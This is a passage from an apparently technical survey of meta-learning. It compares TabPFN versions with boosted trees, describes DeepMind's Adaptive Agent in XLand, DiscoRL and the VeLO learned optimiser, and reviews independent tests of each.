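Table size explains part of the variation in TabPFN's results. *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction* placed TabPFN and boosted trees, especially CatBoost, in the top group on eight hospital datasets, some with only about 300 patients. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), the newer TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 against XGBoost's 0.828 on a diabetes dataset and 0.901 against 0.885 on a heart dataset, but these differences were well within the spread between runs. XGBoost scored higher on two large collections of intensive-care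 records, with 0.819 against 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 against 0.759 on eICU, and these gaps were clearly larger than the spread.

### Large tables and new groups

A prior should matter less as a table grows, because a million rows are enough to rule out most wrong patterns, so a weak prior hurts boosted trees little. Large tables also require a lot of computation from TabPFN, which in the 2025 version grew with the square of the number of rows and of the number of columns.

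Later versions raised the limits considerably:

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Where a version has two networks, the weights are those of the classification network. The limits come from the developers and are not strict; *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists 50,000 rows for TabPFN-2.5. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single list of numbers and then compares whole rows, which makes a million rows possible but loses information when there are also many columns. It supports 2,000 columns with 100,000 rows, and it can handle up to 160 classes, a limit set by training.

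TabPFN-3 supports tables of up to a million rows, but it may not be the best choice for tables that large. Prior Labs reports that it beat boosted trees with eight hours of tuning on 13 datasets of 100,000 to a million rows. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets, found that TabPFN-3 fell far behind on the 22 datasets with more than 100,000 rows. The two tests used different datasets, and only BeyondArena included well-tuned ordinary neural networks. Several Prior Labs employees co-wrote *Beyond IID*, so the benchmark is not independent, but their involvement makes an unfavourable result more credible.

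The same benchmark favors TabPFN and similar networks on smaller tables. Across all 142 datasets, networks pre-trained this way were significantly better than everything else on half and at least as good on another 20%. Only two properties of a dataset reliably hurt them when the others were held constant: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from a group missing from the training rows, such as patients from a new hospital.

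*Screening for Cough Variant Asthma Using the TabPFN Model* illustrates how a model's advantage may not carry over to a new group of patients. TabPFN had a higher ROC AUC than XGBoost on held-out patients (0.964 against 0.890) and on later patients (0.925 against 0.846), but a lower one at a different site (0.858 against 0.912). The uncertainty ranges at that site overlap widely, so the reversal is weak evidence.

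TabPFN-3.5, from September 2026, narrows both gaps. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks the model first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned neural networks still lead on large tables, on new groups and on predictions about later periods. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, the model matches the best tuned networks on new groups. However, on some datasets Prior Labs let the model see which group each row belongs to, while the benchmark's standard procedure removes that column. Some of the gain may come from this change, because *Beyond IID* had already found that an earlier TabPFN improved substantially without the standard preparation of grouped data.

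### Writing the prior as a program

The makers of a conventional method have to choose and program its treatment of missing values. Hollmann and colleagues instead programmed a generator that deletes cells, and relied on training to find a treatment that works. They call this declarative programming by example, in which the designer supplies problems with their solutions and the outer loop finds the algorithm.

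The generator therefore contains the designer's assumptions. The 2025 version deletes cells purely at random. In a hospital, a blood test is often missing because the doctor saw no reason to order it, so the missing result is evidence about the patient. A network that made the best possible predictions for this generator's tables would ignore that evidence, however many patients the hospital's table contained. The remedy is to change the generator. *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) does this for the related task of filling in missing cells. It uses an interchangeable module to produce different patterns of missing data, and trains a specialist network for each pattern.

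TabPFN's successors were improved in the same way. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating curves, so the developers put better examples of them into the generator for TabPFN-3. They also added tables with spatial structure, tables that change over time, tables with many classes, and tasks in which the test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. For TabPFN-3.5 they added more realistic tables in which the test rows come from a new group. Collecting real tables with all these properties would have been slow, and privacy and copyright would have limited what the company could use. Writing the generator takes expertise instead. Google Research's *Introducing TabFM* describes a competing network that also relies on large amounts of synthetic training data.

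It is hard to tell how much of the progress comes from better generators. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) points out that TabPFN v2 changed both the generator and the network's design, so nobody can credit its gains to the generator alone. The same applies to TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5. Several groups have tried to score a generator in advance by measuring how closely its tables resemble real ones, but *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* reports that these attempts have had limited success. Hollmann and colleagues chose their generator's settings by training small trial networks and testing them on a separate collection of real datasets. Real tables therefore influenced TabPFN through the choice of generator settings, even though the network never trained on one.

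## DeepMind's Adaptive Agent in simulated worlds

Unlike TabPFN, which receives its examples in a table, an agent in a world has to collect its own by trying things, and a badly chosen attempt wastes time or makes the task impossible. The Adaptive Agent, DeepMind's puzzle solver from 2023, was the largest early attempt to produce a learner for such problems. The larger of its two versions had 533 million weights and was, as far as the team knew, the largest network anyone had trained from scratch by reinforcement learning.

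### A world whose rules change

The puzzles take place in XLand, a simulator that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). A task in XLand combines a game, a landscape and any other players. The 2021 agents had to do well on their first attempt. DeepMind built XLand 2.0 for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. In this version the rules also differ from task to task, so an agent often has to work them out before it can succeed.

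The objects are walls, cubes, spheres and pyramids, in black, purple or yellow. A goal is a condition, such as holding a black cube, and the agent earns reward for as long as the condition is true. A production rule consists of a condition and a list of new objects. When the condition becomes true, the objects in it disappear and the new ones appear. A program generates single-player tasks as follows:

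1. Draw a goal at random.
2. Add a chain of one to four production rules that the player must trigger in order, to obtain the objects the goal requires.
3. Put the objects for the first rule into a landscape, together with up to ten objects that play no part in the solution.
4. Add dead-end rules, which use up objects but produce only useless ones.
5. Hide some of the information. The program can hide a whole rule, one object wherever it occurs in the rules, or the relation that triggers a rule.

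The agent can't succeed by triggering every rule it can find, because a wrong move may leave it in one of the dead ends for the rest of the trial. Even with tight limits on the number of objects and rules, this scheme allows at least 10^40 different tasks.

The agent sees a 96-by-72-pixel camera image, the goal, and the visible parts of the rules. It also receives its last action and reward, the time left, and the number of trials remaining.

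### What the agent does with several trials

In a test task called Wrong Pair Disappears, the player has to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the player needs. In its first trials, the Adaptive Agent tries different combinations and either finds the right pair or destroys objects it needs. The agent keeps its memory when the landscape resets between trials, so it can avoid the failed combination. Once it has found the right pair, it collects the objects by a shorter route in later trials. By the eighth trial, it earns nearly as much reward as a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks.

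The team measured this on 1,000 held-out tasks from the same generator, with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials per task. The score is the reward in the last trial divided by the most that a fine-tuned copy earned in one trial. The score rose with more trials on more than 80% of the tasks. The gain from one trial to two was especially large. Scores kept rising up to 13 trials, even though the agent had never had more than six in training. In a single trial, it did as well as an agent trained only on single trials, so learning to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

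A second version trained on a mixture of single-player and cooperative tasks. On almost 90% of its test tasks, it improved when given more trials. On 216 tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of the agent earned much more reward than one copy with a partner that acted at random. The copies had apparently learned to divide the work.

The agent explores first and exploits later only because it doesn't know the solution yet. It doesn't give up reward on purpose to gain information. Its first-trial scores were almost identical whether a test had one trial or eight. An agent that planned ahead might accept a lower reward in the first of eight trials to learn more, as the recurrent network did when it used its first pull on the arm that revealed the best one. The team thinks such a sacrifice may rarely increase total reward in XLand, or training may not have taught the agent to make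 it. They point out that training counted the reward from every trial and gave later reward less weight.

### Which ingredients mattered

The team tested the ingredients by removing or varying one at a time, mostly training one network per setting. Five repeated runs of one setting had given similar results, with a standard deviation of at most 0.04 in the median score.

The Adaptive Agent uses a transformer for its memory, which lets it look up individual past moments. A plain recurrent network, like those trained on slot machines, has to compress everything it has seen into a fixed-size set of numbers, and it failed to adapt in XLand. Adding a similar look-up to the recurrent network recovered most of the difference, so access to specific memories seems to matter more than the transformer design as a whole.

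The standard agent can look up 300 stored states directly. Because each of its six layers passes on some older information, its memory can in theory reach back 1,800 steps. Scores kept rising when the team extended that reach to 4,200 steps, even in five-trial tests, which last at most 1,500 steps. The agent apparently makes better use of memories it can look up directly than of information passed through several layers.

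Most randomly drawn tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. One remedy was to have the agent and a policy that does nothing each try a new task ten times. The task entered training only if doing nothing didn't already work, the agent didn't succeed too often, and its results varied between tries.

The second remedy, which worked better, keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the largest prediction errors. Let v(t) be the agent's estimate at step t of the reward still to come, r(t) the reward it then receives and γ a discount factor slightly below 1. The error at that step is

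|r(t) + γ v(t + 1) − v(t)|

The agent's prediction errors are small on tasks it has mastered, where it gets the reward it expects, and on tasks it cannot solve, where it expects no reward and gets none. They are large on tasks it solves only sometimes. The system averages the errors over the last trial, because surprises in earlier trials are a normal part of exploring. A new task replaces the task with the lowest average in the archive if its own average is higher.

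Both methods produced much better agents than choosing tasks at random did, with less training. The archive method had its largest advantage in tests with many trials. Under both methods, the selected tasks became more complex during training, although neither method measured complexity.

For its first four billion steps, the agent learned partly by imitating a smaller network that had already trained in XLand. The agent chose its own actions, but training also pulled its action probabilities towards the smaller network's. A transformer with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million when both trained without this imitation, but clearly better when both trained with it.

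A teacher helped even when it was the same size as its student and the teacher's training counted towards the total. The team suspects that a network forms bad internal representations early in training, and that a new network can avoid them by starting from good behaviour. A third generation improved less than the second.

Larger networks scored higher after the same number of steps, particularly on the hardest tasks and in tests with many trials, but they needed more computation per step. With a fixed computation budget, the smallest network could train for 97 billion steps and the largest for only 5 billion, and a medium-sized one with 141 million weights in total did best. The team notes that the software ran large networks inefficiently when they acted in the simulator. When the team counted only the computation used to update the weights, larger networks were still ahead, but by less.

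Agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after 13 trials in tests. Agents trained on up to 24 trials, with a memory four times as long, kept improving in tests that lasted more than half an hour. Most of that gain came from the extra training trials, and the longer memory didn't help without them.

Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also raised scores, especially for the larger of the two networks tested. The complexity of the tasks also seemed to matter. When every task took place in the same empty room, networks above a certain size did worse than smaller ones, which did not happen with varied landscapes. But the agents in the two experiments had different teachers, so the landscapes may not be the only cause of the difference.

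### The full production cost

The minimum given earlier, four billion steps or seventeen years of play, covers only the phase with the teacher. In total, the single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps and its teacher for 25 billion. Together, that is about 530 years of play at the agent's normal pace of 7.5 steps per second. Training took five weeks on 64 of Google's machine-learning chips, and the agent was still improving when the team stopped. The finished network has 353 million weights. The agent's 25 billion training tasks combined 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games.

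The earlier break-even example assumed one billion training steps. With 125 billion steps and the same saving per task, the learner breaks even after about 125,000 tasks instead of 1,001. That figure excludes the experiments needed to find the training recipe. Comparing seven network sizes alone took 525 billion steps, though the team could have built the agent without all of those steps.

The number of steps is also a poor measure of the computing resources used in training when simulators differ. The Adaptive Agent's training averaged about 41,000 steps per second on 64 chips. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a much simpler grid version of XLand, in which training runs at nearly a million steps per second on a single graphics processor.

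### The comparison with people

The team wrote 30 single-player tasks by hand and gave them to 100 people. Each person first practised on 23 other tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Because people would remember a task they had already seen, each person did each task with only one number of trials (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). This left about 19 people for each combination of task and number of trials.

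People and the agent both improved with more trials, and the agent's median score rose at least as steeply as people's, especially over the first few. Both adapted on most tasks, but on a few only one succeeded. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. People managed this but the agent didn't, probably because its training tasks almost never required a tool. In a version of Small Workstation that shows all the rules, the player has to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. Only the agent could do this, which the team attributes to the precise control it requires.

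The team also let the agent watch a demonstration in the first trial through its own camera. This helped with short routes and with solutions that used one or two rules. In one task the agent tended to walk to a black cube on the left instead of the yellow one on the right, and a human demonstration corrected that. But neither demonstrations nor fine-tuning on the test tasks enabled it to solve Spacer Tool.

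The comparison supports a claim about how quickly the agent learns within a task, but not a precise ranking. The human players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, but they also saw a much sharper image and had unlimited time, not counted as part of the trial, to read the goal and visible rules beforehand. A more serious problem is that the team chose the agent's training settings partly by its scores on these same 30 tasks. Although the agent never trained on them, its results are probably somewhat better than they would be on 30 new tasks.

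People also had far less practice before the test. They learned how XLand works from 23 tasks, while the agent and its teacher needed 125 billion steps. People could learn from so few tasks because they already knew about space, objects and tools, so the 23 tasks don't include all the experience behind their performance either.

### How new the held-out tasks were

The games and landscapes in the 1,000 test tasks don't occur in training, but the same program generated both sets of tasks from the same parts. Four shapes and three colours make 12 kinds of object. In estimating XLand's size, the team counts seven relations, such as "near" and "hold", which together with the objects give roughly 1,000 possible conditions for a rule. Each of the 500,000 training games has at least one rule, so each condition occurs at least 500 times on average. A test task can therefore combine rules in new ways,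 but the agent has almost always had a chance to practise each rule's condition.

There are too many possible tasks for memorisation to help, so the agent has to learn the right combination during the test. However, it has already learned in training what a rule is, which relations can trigger one and that some rules are traps. In terms of the coin example, its prior covers every world the generator can produce, and each trial rules some of them out.

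The hand-written tasks differ more from the training tasks. In Push, Don't Lift, for example, hidden rules destroy any object the player lifts, while most training tasks require lifting. But the hand-written tasks still use XLand's objects, relations and physics. The agent failed on Spacer Tool even though the task is made entirely of familiar parts, so even within XLand its speed depends on how often training required a similar kind of solution. The team did not test the agent in another simulator or with a type of goal missing from training.

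Nikulin and colleagues ran the second kind of test, though with a much simpler learner. They removed some types of goal from training, kept all types of rule, and tested the agent on tasks with the missing goals. It scored far lower on these than on the training tasks, even in the simplest set. They also trained their agent on the most varied set for one trillion steps, eight times as many as the Adaptive Agent and its teacher used together. Its performance was still far from optimal.

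These results are consistent with DeepMind's. Nikulin and colleagues used a plain recurrent network with no teacher and no automatic choice of tasks, and DeepMind had already found that such a network fails in XLand. Their agent also had a harder problem, because it could see neither the rules nor the goal. Their trillion steps show that more experience cannot make up for a weak recipe. Whether the Adaptive Agent's full recipe would handle new types of goal is unknown.

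### The robot hand as an earlier case

Four years earlier, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, OpenAI had trained an inner learner on a single task while varying the simulated physics. Ordinary software works out which faces to turn, and the network only moves the fingers. The network isn't given the cube's weight or the strength of gravity, so it has to infer whatever it needs from how the cube moves.

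The algorithm that widened the range of simulated conditions started with a single world. It then repeatedly set one quantity, such as friction, to the edge of its current range and measured the network's average performance. It widened the range a little if the average was good enough and narrowed it if the average was poor. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. Like DeepMind's archive, this kept the training tasks close to the limit of what the network could do. On the block-turning task, networks trained on wide ranges from the start learned much more slowly than those whose ranges widened gradually.

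On the physical hand, with sensors inside the cube, the best network completed two of ten attempts at a sequence equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube. It got at least halfway in six. With cameras alone, it completed none and got halfway in two.

The evidence that the network learns while it handles the cube comes from 10,000 simulated runs of 50 flips each, where a flip turns the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The first flip took about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. Some of this improvement has nothing to do with learning, because the cube starts in a random and often awkward position. OpenAI therefore disturbed the system after the tenth and thirtieth flips, when the cube was already well placed:

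- Erasing the network's memory made the next flips slower, and then the speed recovered. The increase was much smaller than the delay on the first flip, so much of that first delay came from the cube's position.
- Changing the physics without warning also slowed the network down, and it dropped the cube or got stuck more often than after a memory loss. It was probably still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
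- Disabling a random joint caused a jump in failures, which then declined. The network never did quite as well as in runs where the joint had been broken from the start.

OpenAI also trained a small separate network to predict physical properties from the first network's memory. At the start of a run, its predictions of whether the cube was larger or smaller than average were no better than chance. Within about ten seconds, they were right more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, accuracy reached only 50 to 60%, perhaps because mass matters little when the hand moves the cube slowly.

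OpenAI's robot hand learns a few physical quantities within seconds, while the Adaptive Agent discovers the rules of a game within minutes. Yet the hand's training took 13,000 years of simulated experience, about 25 times the Adaptive Agent's 530. Part of the difference is that OpenAI's figure covers months of successive versions, while DeepMind's covers only the final agent and its teacher. Still, the amount of experience needed to train a learner doesn't depend only on how much it can find out, since controlling 20 joints well enough to turn a cube is difficult even when the physics is known.

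### Whether the findings held

DeepMind did not make XLand public, as Nikulin and colleagues note, so outside researchers could not simply repeat the experiment. Hoppmann and Scholz's May 2026 survey still ends its history of the field's landmark systems with the Adaptive Agent.

The closest evidence from 2026, from Grigsby and colleagues' work with simulated robots, only partly supports the 2023 findings. Their agent MetaBFM succeeded on new goals for a familiar skill, which fits the Adaptive Agent's success with new combinations of familiar parts. But standard meta-reinforcement learning failed on new kinds of reward, a change that DeepMind's tests did not cover. That failure is closer to the grid-world agent's poor results on goal types missing from its training.

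The Adaptive Agent kept improving over many trials only if it had trained with many. MetaBFM's reward-free component, however, kept improving past its two training episodes. Training with many trials may therefore be necessary for agents that learn only from reward and keep what they learn in memory, rather than for fast learners in general.

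## Learning rules found by search: DiscoRL and VeLO

TabPFN and the Adaptive Agent keep everything they learn about a new task in their internal activity. This lets them learn quickly, but the activity can hold only a limited amount of information. An ordinary network stores what it learns in its weights, so it can keep improving for hundreds of millions of steps. But it learns slowly, and a person wrote the rule that changes its weights.

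With a learned update rule, the outer loop finds that rule. Let θ stand for the agent's weights and η for the weights of the rule, which is usually a neural network itself. Each update on a new task is

θ(t + 1) = θ(t) + U(recent experience; η)

The outer loop fixes η before the first new task. θ starts at random values and changes throughout the task.

Such a rule may also work on a wider range of tasks. Its inputs can be limited to quantities that exist in every task, such as rewards and the agent's own predictions, without the picture on the screen. The same rule can then train agents with different inputs, actions and sizes. However, the agent starts each task knowing nothing about it, so it needs millions of steps, where the Adaptive Agent needs hundreds or thousands. An agent trained with a good rule can need less experience than one trained with a hand-written rule, but it still won't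 succeed within a few trials.

### Evolved Policy Gradients and the price of one evaluation

In reinforcement learning, a person normally writes the loss function, the quantity that gradient training reduces. In *Evolved Policy Gradients* (2018), Houthooft and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that turns the agent's recent experience into a loss. To find good weights for this network, they used evolution strategies, a search method loosely modelled on biological evolution:

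1. Make many variants of the current η, each with a small random change ε.
2. With each variant, train a new agent from scratch on a task from the distribution.
3. Measure the reward F that the trained agent earns.
4. Move η towards the changes that led to high rewards and away from those that led to low ones.

The estimated direction of improvement is the average of

ε × F(η + σε) / σ

where σ sets the size of the random changes. If one change leads to an agent that earns 120 and the opposite change to an agent that earns 100, η moves a little towards the first.

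The method doesn't require calculating how η affected the agent's training, but it gets only one number, F, from all of an agent's experience. With 100 variants per round, 1,000 rounds and a million steps per agent, the search uses 100 billion steps. If each agent has to train ten times as long, the search uses ten times as many steps. Houthooft and colleagues therefore worked with fairly small simulated tasks. On these tasks, their learned loss trained agents faster than a standard hand-written method did, and it also worked on some tasks outside the training distribution.

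### How DiscoRL works

DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), avoids training a whole agent for every outer evaluation. An earlier DeepMind project, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), found update rules mostly in simple grid worlds. According to *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), nobody knew when LPG began whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as the value function, the agent's prediction of future reward.

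*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, describes the five outputs of the DiscoRL agent. The designers chose the meaning of three: the policy, the value of each action and an auxiliary prediction of the policy. The other two, y and z, are lists of numbers with no assigned meaning. Both depend on the current observation, and z also depends on the action. The outer loop can use them for whatever predictions help learning.

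The rule is a recurrent network called the meta-network. It receives a short stretch of the agent's experience, consisting of the agent's outputs, the rewards and signals that mark the end of an episode. It produces a target for the policy, for y and for z. Gradient training then moves the agent's outputs towards the targets by reducing

D(π*, π) + D(y*, y) + D(z*, z) + auxiliary terms

where the stars mark the targets and D measures the distance between two distributions, much like the KL term in TabPFN's loss. The auxiliary terms train the two remaining outputs.

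The meta-network processes each stretch from end to start, so later events and predictions can influence earlier targets. Most hand-written rules depend on bootstrapping, which means correcting an earlier prediction using a later one instead of waiting for the final result. DiscoRL's meta-network started with random weights and learned to bootstrap during training. The evidence is that changing the agent's later predictions strongly changed the earlier targets.

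The outer loop improves the meta-network by calculating how its weights affect the agent's reward. Suppose an agent has a single weight, and the rule changes it from θ₀ to θ₁ = θ₀ + η × g, where g comes from the agent's experience. If J is the reward the agent earns after the update, the chain rule of calculus gives

dJ/dη = g × dJ/dθ₁

If g = 2 and the reward rises by 3 per unit of θ₁, the derivative of the reward with respect to η is 6, so raising η by 0.01 raises the reward by about 0.06. For a rule with many thousands of weights, the same calculation gives the direction in which to adjust all of them at once. Evolution strategies would have to estimate that direction by comparing many separately trained agents.

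In the real system, many agents learn in parallel, each in its own environment, sharing one meta-network. The outer loop calculates how the meta-network's weights affected a window of recent updates in each agent and combines the results, so it can improve the rule while the agents are still learning. After 20 to 200 million steps, a new agent with random weights replaces an old one, so the rule is trained on both new and experienced agents.

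### What DiscoRL cost and how well it works

The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. The second, Disco103, came from the same games plus ProcGen, a set of 16 games with program-generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Finding Disco57 took 128 agents and 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's machine-learning chips (TPUs). Finding Disco103 took 206 agents and 60 hours on 2,048 cores.

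Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game (Gaspard 2026, *GREMLIN*), or roughly 34 billion steps in all. That is about a quarter of what the Adaptive Agent and its teacher used. The same amount of experience would train only 171 agents for 200 million steps each, which is too few evaluations for evolution strategies to achieve much.

Disco57 scored 13.86 on Atari, more than any previously published hand-written rule, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play normally counts as 0 and a human player as 1. The agents started from scratch, but the outer loop had tuned the rule on these same games, so the score does not measure performance on held-out tasks.

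Agents using Disco57 were evaluated on three benchmarks outside its training distribution. On ProcGen, they did better than all published methods in the comparison. On Crafter, a survival game, they were competitive. On NetHack, a very long and difficult dungeon game, they would have come third in a 2021 competition, without the special rewards and hand-made subtasks that competitors can add. These games have very different observations and actions from Atari, so what Disco57 learned was not specific to Atari's pictures or controls.

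Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best known result on the puzzle game Sokoban, although neither rule had trained on these benchmarks. Oh and colleagues report that rules improved as the number, variety and complexity of the environments grew. Comparing the two published rules is not enough to show this, because finding Disco103 also took nearly twice as many core-hours.

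The break-even formula can roughly estimate how many tasks such a rule must be used on to save as many steps as its production took. If Disco57 cut the steps an agent needs per task from 200 million to 100 million, it would take about 342 tasks to make up for the 34 billion steps used to produce the rule. If it saved only 10%, it would take about 1,710 tasks. DeepMind released Disco103's weights for anyone to use, so many users' tasks can count toward that rule's break-even point.

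### Independent tests of Disco103

Gaspard tested Disco103 on six small tasks, along with DQN, DeepMind's hand-written Atari algorithm from the 2010s. He also tested GREMLIN, his own low-cost version of DiscoRL. He found GREMLIN's rule using 16 artificial games whose physics and rewards come from random neural networks, with 225 million steps and about 616 hours of graphics-processor time. The average scores of five agents after four million steps were:

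| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 did worse than DQN on four of the six tasks, including Breakout and Space Invaders, two Atari games it had trained on. But Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for four million steps instead of the usual 200 million. For a learned update rule, the training distribution therefore includes the kind of agent and the length of its training as well as the game. An outer loop that optimizes performance after 200 million steps does little to select for efficiency in the first four million.

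GREMLIN's rule beat the untrained rule on all six tasks, although it had been trained only on artificial games. It was worse than DQN on every task, and its results varied widely. On Space Invaders, three agents scored between 271 and 284, and the other two scored 19 and 34. A far smaller budget than DeepMind's can therefore produce a useful rule, though it has not yet produced a competitive one.

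The Disco103 rule has a memory that carries information from one update to the next over an agent's whole life, so some learning in activations happens here too. In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) tested this memory by erasing it after every update while agents learned Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball. With the memory intact, agents learned well whether the rewards were a thousand times smaller or larger than normal. When it was erased, they still coped with larger rewards but not with much smaller ones. The memory apparently helps the rule adjust to the size of the rewards, which engineers often have to do by hand.

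When Luo reversed the controls in Catch, DQN recovered slightly better than Disco103 if both had stores of old experience of the same size. Disco103 seemed to recover faster when DQN had a larger store, but DQN kept training on that old experience after the reversal. On DeepSea, a test of exploration in which reward is hard to find, Disco103 solved about as many of the difficult versions as DQN and A2C, another hand-written method.

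A more dependable advantage of Disco103 may be that it needs less tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with MAPPO, a hand-written algorithm for several cooperating agents, on two tasks. Searching for better settings improved MAPPO's scores by 0.06 and 0.12, although the second gain could be due to chance. For Disco103, the gains were 0.001 and 0.016, both indistinguishable from zero. The experience used to find good settings is part of the total experience used to learn a new task, but comparisons of single training runs leave it out.

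### VeLO, a learned optimiser

An optimiser is the part of gradient training that turns gradients into weight changes. The simplest one multiplies each gradient by a fixed number, the learning rate. Adam, the usual choice, also adjusts for the size of each weight's recent gradients. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimiser from Google that uses neural networks instead of a formula.

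VeLO divides its work between large and small networks so that it doesn't slow training too much. For each table of weights in the model, a recurrent network with 512 units receives summaries of the gradients, the current loss and the fraction of training completed. It then sets up a tiny network, with four units in each hidden layer, that calculates the change to each weight in the table. A model may have hundreds of millions of weights but far fewer tables, so the larger network runs much less often than the tiny ones.

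VeLO is designed to reach a low loss after a fixed number of training steps. It therefore improves what Hoppmann and Scholz call adaptation speed, but the model it trains may still need as many examples as it would with another optimizer.

The outer loop used evolution strategies, and each evaluation trained a model to completion. Metz and colleagues accepted this much computation for two reasons. Tiny changes to an optimiser can completely change the outcome of a long training run, which makes exact gradients erratic, while evolution strategies average over many such changes. Complete runs also let the outer loop optimise the final loss directly. The training tasks combined many kinds of networks, datasets and loss functions. The outer loop ran on between 1,000 and 4,000 chips for about four weeks, using roughly 4,000 TPU-months. That is about 24 times the device-hours used for Disco103,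 though the devices may not be equivalent.

The developers tested VeLO on 83 small tasks similar to the training tasks. VeLO was faster than Adam with the best of 15 learning rates on all 83, more than four times as fast on about half, and more than 16 times as fast on 14%. On over 85% of the tasks, a single run with VeLO also beat the best of 1,000 runs with differently tuned versions of NAdamW, a stronger optimiser than Adam.

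VeLO's developers also reported where it fails. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs of more than 200,000 steps. It had trouble continuing a run that had already finished. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk less well with VeLO than with Adam, and with a different training method it only learned to stand still. VeLO had never trained on reinforcement learning, and few of its training tasks involved models with even 25 million weights.

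A year later, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023), in *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, tested VeLO against five hand-written optimisers in their default settings on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. Adam reached the target for training loss or accuracy on all four tasks within the time limit, while VeLO reached it on only one. VeLO reached the target for performance on new data on three tasks, and Adam on one. VeLO had been trained to minimise training loss, so its success on new data may be partly accidental. Rezk and colleagues suggest that several of these models overfitted their training data, and that overfitting was milder with VeLO because it was worse at reducing the training loss.

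VeLO also turned out to need a setting, because the user has to enter the planned number of training steps. When the number entered was 75% of the true number, VeLO reached the training target on one task but missed it on another.

The two evaluations disagree even about individual tasks. The developers had found VeLO at least as good as tuned Adam on five of six MLCommons tasks. The exception was a task with molecular graphs. When Rezk and colleagues compared the optimizers on four tasks after a fixed number of steps, that task was the only one on which VeLO had a lower training loss than Adam. The baseline's settings can evidently change which optimizer comes out ahead. Neither result supports a general fourfold speed-up on large tasks.

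If VeLO halved training compute, users would recover 4,000 TPU-months only after applying it to training that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months. Training a few large models could take that much, but VeLO does worst on large models.

Later learned optimisers have taken much less compute to train. Moudgil and colleagues reported in 2025 that their optimiser, Celo, trained in 24 hours of GPU time and beat tuned hand-written optimisers on varied tasks outside its training distribution. Like the first figures for VeLO, this result comes from the optimiser's own developers. If it holds up, VeLO needed most of its compute because its training recipe was an early one, not because every learned optimiser needs that much.

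### Gradients, evolution and language models as search methods

Exact gradients get more information from each agent than evolution strategies do. But following the effect of η through a whole training run takes too much memory and often becomes unstable, so the calculation stops after a window of updates. A rule that explores widely may reduce reward within the window and recover it much later, in which case the truncated gradient includes only the early loss. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, cite earlier work in which evolution often found better rules than gradients, despite being less efficient.

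A search can also look for a formula or short program instead of network weights. Random changes to programs rarely help, so such a search takes many attempts. The search that found Lion, an optimiser from 2023, evaluated 30,000 programs, even though it started from known optimisers. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation would require training an agent.

A language model can propose better candidates. It receives an existing algorithm as a starting point, suggests a change in code, and gets the test result before making its next suggestion. Such searches usually evaluate only tens of algorithms. Goldie and colleagues compared this approach with the others on several parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, using OpenAI's o3-mini as the language model. They left out direct program search as too expensive, and instead tried to copy trained network rules into formulas or into new networks.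 They summarise the differences roughly as follows:

| Method | Experience needed | Speed of search | Copes with complex rules | Readable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a network by evolution or gradients | High | Slow | Best | No |
| Copying that network into another | None extra | Medium to slow | Well | No |
| Copying that network into a formula | None extra | Medium to slow | Badly | Partly |
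| Proposals from a language model | Low | Fast | Moderately | Yes |

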